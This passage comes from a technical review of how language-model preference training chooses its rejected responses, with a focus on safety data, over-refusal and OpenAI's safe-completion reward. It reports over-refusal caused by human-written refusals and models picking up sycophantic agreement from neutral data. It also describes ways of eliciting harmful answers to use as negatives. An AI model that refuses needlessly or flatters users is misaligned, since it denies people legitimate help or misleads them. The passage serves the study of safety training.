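| 7B, AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B, IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| 7B, safety | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B, MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| 32B, AlpacaEval 2 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B, IFEval | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| 32B, safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO brought large gains in mathematics and chat, but safety barely changed in the smaller model and fell by 3.2 points in the larger one. About a tenth of the DPO prompts came from safety datasets. Qwen 3 32B scored only 81.6 on the same safety tests with its reasoning mode off, so on some of those prompts the chosen response may have been less safe than what Olmo would have written. According to the formula for the minimum of the DPO loss, this would do no harm if Qwen 3 0.6B complied with harmful requests more often than Qwen 3 32B. But a very small model may also fail by rambling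 or misreading the request, and a model learns little from such a pair about when to refuse.

Lambert notes that Hugging Face used the same two Qwen models for its 3-billion-parameter model, described in *SmolLM3*. Its developers replaced DPO with anchored preference optimization (APO). Of the several versions of this loss, they picked one meant for cases where the chosen responses are far better than the current model's, according to besthub.dev's *Smol Training Playbook*, a summary of the developers' account. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), another reader's summary, reports that the gain on instruction-following tests such as IFEval was 15 to 20 points.

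Olmo's reasoning models lost 1.4 to 2.0 points on IFEval in the DPO stage, although their negatives came from the same small model. The difference could come from the loss function, the prompts or a weaker starting model with more room to improve. Whatever the cause, a developer can't use one recipe's success with a pair of models to predict the effect of that pair in another recipe.

### The same kind of pair in other models

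*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) tested how well one strong and one weak model can replace a varied dataset. The starting model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, averaged 40.19% over seven benchmarks.

| Source of the pairs | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Mixed preference data made for OLMo 2 1B | +3.18 points |
| OLMo 2 32B chosen, OLMo 2 1B rejected | +1.32 points |
| Qwen 3 32B chosen, Qwen 3 0.6B rejected | +0.17 points |
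| Qwen 3 4B chosen, Qwen 3 0.6B rejected | +0.15 points |

The pair of models that Olmo 3's developers used had almost no effect in this experiment. Pairs from single models also fell short with OLMo 2 1B, the model the mixed data was designed for, so a mismatch between dataset and model doesn't explain the result. Over 40% of the mixed data's gain came from IFEval, and these models are much smaller than Olmo 3. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the Olmo results, but it shows that a large gap in ability between the two sources isn't enough by itself.

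Pairs labelled by source can also teach a model habits that nobody selected. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can pick up a tendency to agree with the user from preference data on neutral subjects, in tests that included Olmo 3's instruction data. If the strong model agrees with users more often than the weak one, the chosen responses differ from the rejected ones in agreement as well as in accuracy and style. A judge who compares individual responses can at least reject an agreeable but wrong answer.

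### Pairs from the model's own samples

*OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) uses only the policy's own responses in its preference pairs. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter agent that searches the web over many steps. After SFT on 33,000 research sessions recorded with proprietary models, the agent attempted each task several times, and a stronger model scored the attempts. The two best and two worst attempts made four pairs, and the researchers kept only pairs whose two scores differed. About 21,000 pairs remained for one DPO stage.

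DPO raised scores on all six benchmarks by 1.0 to 3.9 points. Accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, rose from 47.6% to 51.5%. Zhou and colleagues chose frozen-model pairs mainly to save money. Fifty steps of online reinforcement learning cost about $350 in search fees, while DPO needs paid searches only to produce the sessions. Zhou and colleagues don't compare these negatives with sessions from another model.

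*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a similar trial, which NVIDIA's developers did not use in their released model. The model sometimes tried to call a tool, such as a code interpreter, when the prompt offered none. The developers sampled 32 solutions from the model for each of 2,000 mathematics and science problems. They used solutions that called a missing tool as negatives in some of the data, and solutions with wrong final answers in other parts.

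After 50 training steps, the share of answers with a false tool call fell from 8.33% to 0.7% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and accuracy rose from 65.15% to 69.19%. The developers left DPO out because reinforcement learning had already achieved comparable results. If more developers published such trials, readers could more easily tell which sources of negatives fail and which ones the developers didn't need.

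### The student's default answer as the negative

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained models to adopt one of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, loving or poetic. The chosen responses came from a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, which read a description of the persona and answered in character. The rejected responses were the answers that the model being trained gave to the same prompts without the description.

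All three students (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) were instruction-tuned releases that had not yet been through character training, so the negatives show how a finished assistant normally answers. The negatives came from these frozen models in a single round. SFT followed the DPO stage, using text that the student wrote about itself or in conversation with itself.

No judge compared the responses, and many of the negatives were probably good answers in the wrong manner. When asked where to buy steroids, Llama originally replied that it couldn't help. After training, the caring version also declined but gently suggested healthier approaches. A pair for that prompt would therefore contain two refusals, and training on such pairs reduced refusals in the experiment by Razin and colleagues. Maiya and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the starting model and an SFT term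 on the chosen responses. The SFT term had prevented the drop in refusals in the earlier experiment.

In experiments by He and colleagues, always choosing another model's response over the policy's own made the policy worse. Maiya and colleagues used the same arrangement but reported little or no loss of general ability. The added terms and the different goal may each explain part of the difference. A policy that learns only to recognise the teacher's style has not become more accurate, but it has largely acquired a persona. Separating these explanations would require a run with different negatives.

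| Recipe | Chosen response | Rejected response | Preference stages | Test of the negatives' source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Preferred by people, from recent Meta models | The other response | 6 | No |
| Olmo 3, reasoning version | Qwen 3 32B | Qwen 3 0.6B | 1 | No, but SFT on the strong model's reasoning did harm |
| OffSeeker | Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 1 | No |
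| Open Character Training | Larger model in character | Student's default answer | 1 | No |

### Refusals from people and refusals from the model

*Index SLM Technical Report* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of building safety pairs for Bilibili's Chinese and English model, which has 1.9 billion parameters. In the first, the developers used refusals from a human-written collection as the chosen responses and the SFT model's own responses as the rejected ones. In the second, they used a system prompt to instruct the SFT model to refuse, and took its refusal as the chosen response.

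The human-written refusals made the model refuse too often and lose abilities it had before (catastrophic forgetting). The self-generated refusals taught it to refuse unsafe requests without these side effects, so the developers adopted them. The developers give no figures for either outcome, and they specify the rejected response only for the human-written version. The only difference they describe between the two versions is who wrote the chosen response, so the comparison doesn't show whether the model's own outputs make good negatives.

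According to the developers, the SFT model assigned low probability to the human-written refusals, so training had to change the model a lot to make them likely. Their example suggests another reason. For a request about making a computer virus, the human-written refusal is a stock apology that would fit any request, while the self-generated one mentions the specific request. A model can learn to give a stock apology in response to any request, including one from someone who wants to warn a grandmother about fake bank messages. A fairer test would compare human-written and self-generated refusals that are equally specific.

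Wang and colleagues saw the opposite failure with similar pairs. Their models gave more harmful answers after training on these pairs than after training on others. Their chosen responses didn't have to be refusals. In Bilibili's data, every chosen safety response was a refusal, so a model that learned only a shallow difference between chosen and rejected responses could easily have learned to refuse more often.

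### Unsafe answers and over-refusals as negatives

NVIDIA's developers used two kinds of negatives in the safety data for Nemotron 3 Nano. For a harmful prompt, the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe. For a safe prompt, the chosen response is a helpful answer and the rejected one is an unnecessary refusal. The DOOR and TRACE experiments did not use both kinds.

Five open-source models wrote candidates for both the chosen and rejected responses. A safety classifier and other filters removed candidates that didn't fit their label. The developers then picked one chosen and one rejected response at random for each prompt. Because the same models wrote both kinds of response, authorship is a poor predictor of the label, which reduces the risk of the shortcut that He and colleagues suspected. Some cues may remain, because a response to an unusual prompt can have an unusual tone.

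These pairs trained a reward model, not Nemotron itself. The policy then generated 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model compared them. The negatives were the policy's own low-scoring responses, so they stayed on-policy throughout. Outside text influenced the training only through the reward model's scores.

This division avoids pushing the policy away from text it would never write. However, a reward model trained on other models' blatant failures may miss subtler ones. For instance, it might recognise a plain scam message but give a high score to the same message inside a lesson on fraud. NVIDIA's developers don't report how accurate the reward model was on Nemotron's own unsafe answers or compare this data with another source of negatives.

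### The supply problem

A model that already refuses most harmful requests produces few harmful answers to use as negatives. Drawing more samples helps only up to a point, because rare failures are also hard to identify. Suppose a model complies once in 1,000 attempts, and a classifier catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 1% of refusals. Among 100,000 samples, the classifier flags 100 harmful answers and 999 refusals, so only about 9% of the flagged answers are harmful. Training against the rest would make good refusals less likely.

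Developers therefore obtain harmful answers in other ways. NVIDIA's developers sampled models directly and kept the answers a classifier flagged, and also used prompts designed to make models comply. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the model to comply. A developer can also use an earlier version with less safety training. Unnecessary refusals can be scarce for the same reason, and NVIDIA's developers obtained them by instructing models to refuse.

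| Source of the harmful answer | Distance from the policy's normal outputs |
|---|---|
| The policy, given the ordinary request | None, though these answers are rare |
| The policy, given a prompt that encourages compliance | Same model, but an unlikely answer to the ordinary request |
| Earlier version with less safety training | Similar style, but later training may have removed the failure |
| Copy fine-tuned to comply | Similar knowledge, with a tone that partly reflects the added examples |
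| Other models | Different style, and perhaps failures that the policy never has |

The developers don't report log-probabilities that would measure these distances, so the table is a judgement based on how each answer comes about.

An elicited answer can be on-policy for one prompt and off-policy for another. Suppose a model begins to comply with the bank request 60% of the time when a special prompt encourages it, but only 0.1% of the time otherwise. If the developer pairs the elicited answer with the request alone, the answer's opening words are very unlikely. Those words probably account for much of the mismatch, because a model that has started to comply is more likely to continue.

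This mismatch may do little harm at the opening, because squeezing mostly strengthens refusals in a model that already refuses nearly every time. But the update barely changes the rare cases in which the model complies, and it can encourage over-refusal if the training data has no harmless requests to balance it.

Squeezing is a greater risk after the opening, where the most likely next words may continue the harmful answer. The harmful openings in the DOOR training data help guard against this.

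### Safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI described a new training goal that also changes which responses are negatives. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* that refusal training makes a model depend too much on how a request sounds. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave detailed technical instructions for igniting fireworks material when the question was neutrally worded, but refused to give the same information when the wording suggested bad intent.

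Refusal training rewards a model for deciding correctly whether to comply. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, instead rewards the answer:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

Here s is the safety of the response and h is its helpfulness, both from 0 to 1. Helpfulness includes offering a safe alternative or explaining a refusal. Severe violations get a safety score of 0, and minor ones get a score between 0 and 1.

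The table applies this to four invented responses to the bank request, with illustrative scores. The last column assumes a method such as GRPO, in which a response with a below-average reward acts as a negative. Yuan and colleagues don't specify their method.

| Response | s | h | Reward | Difference from average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete scam message | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.31 |
| "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.21 |
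| Refusal with a list of warning signs | 1 | 0.7 | 0.70 | +0.39 |
| Vague outline of a scam message | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | +0.14 |

Under refusal training, the short refusal would be a correct response. Here it is a negative because the policy also produced a more useful refusal. As the last row shows, multiplying the two scores risks rewarding a borderline answer more than a safe but unhelpful one. How often this happens depends on how much minor violations lower the safety score.

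Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training by comparing two otherwise matched models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The training improved safety on prompts that could serve good or bad purposes, and left it about the same on plainly harmless and plainly malicious ones. Among safe responses to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest score.

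Human reviewers provide a more independent check because they did not see OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. Safe-completion training changed the SFT examples, the reward and the preferred behaviour together, so these results don't isolate the effect of treating short refusals as negatives.

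The method also eases part of the supply problem. A policy that never complies with a request still writes better and worse refusals, so it can keep learning from its own samples. Reinforcement learning also gives some protection against the drop in refusals that Razin and colleagues saw with fixed pairs. If a harmful answer starts to appear in the policy's samples, it receives a reward near zero, provided that the safety scorer recognises it.
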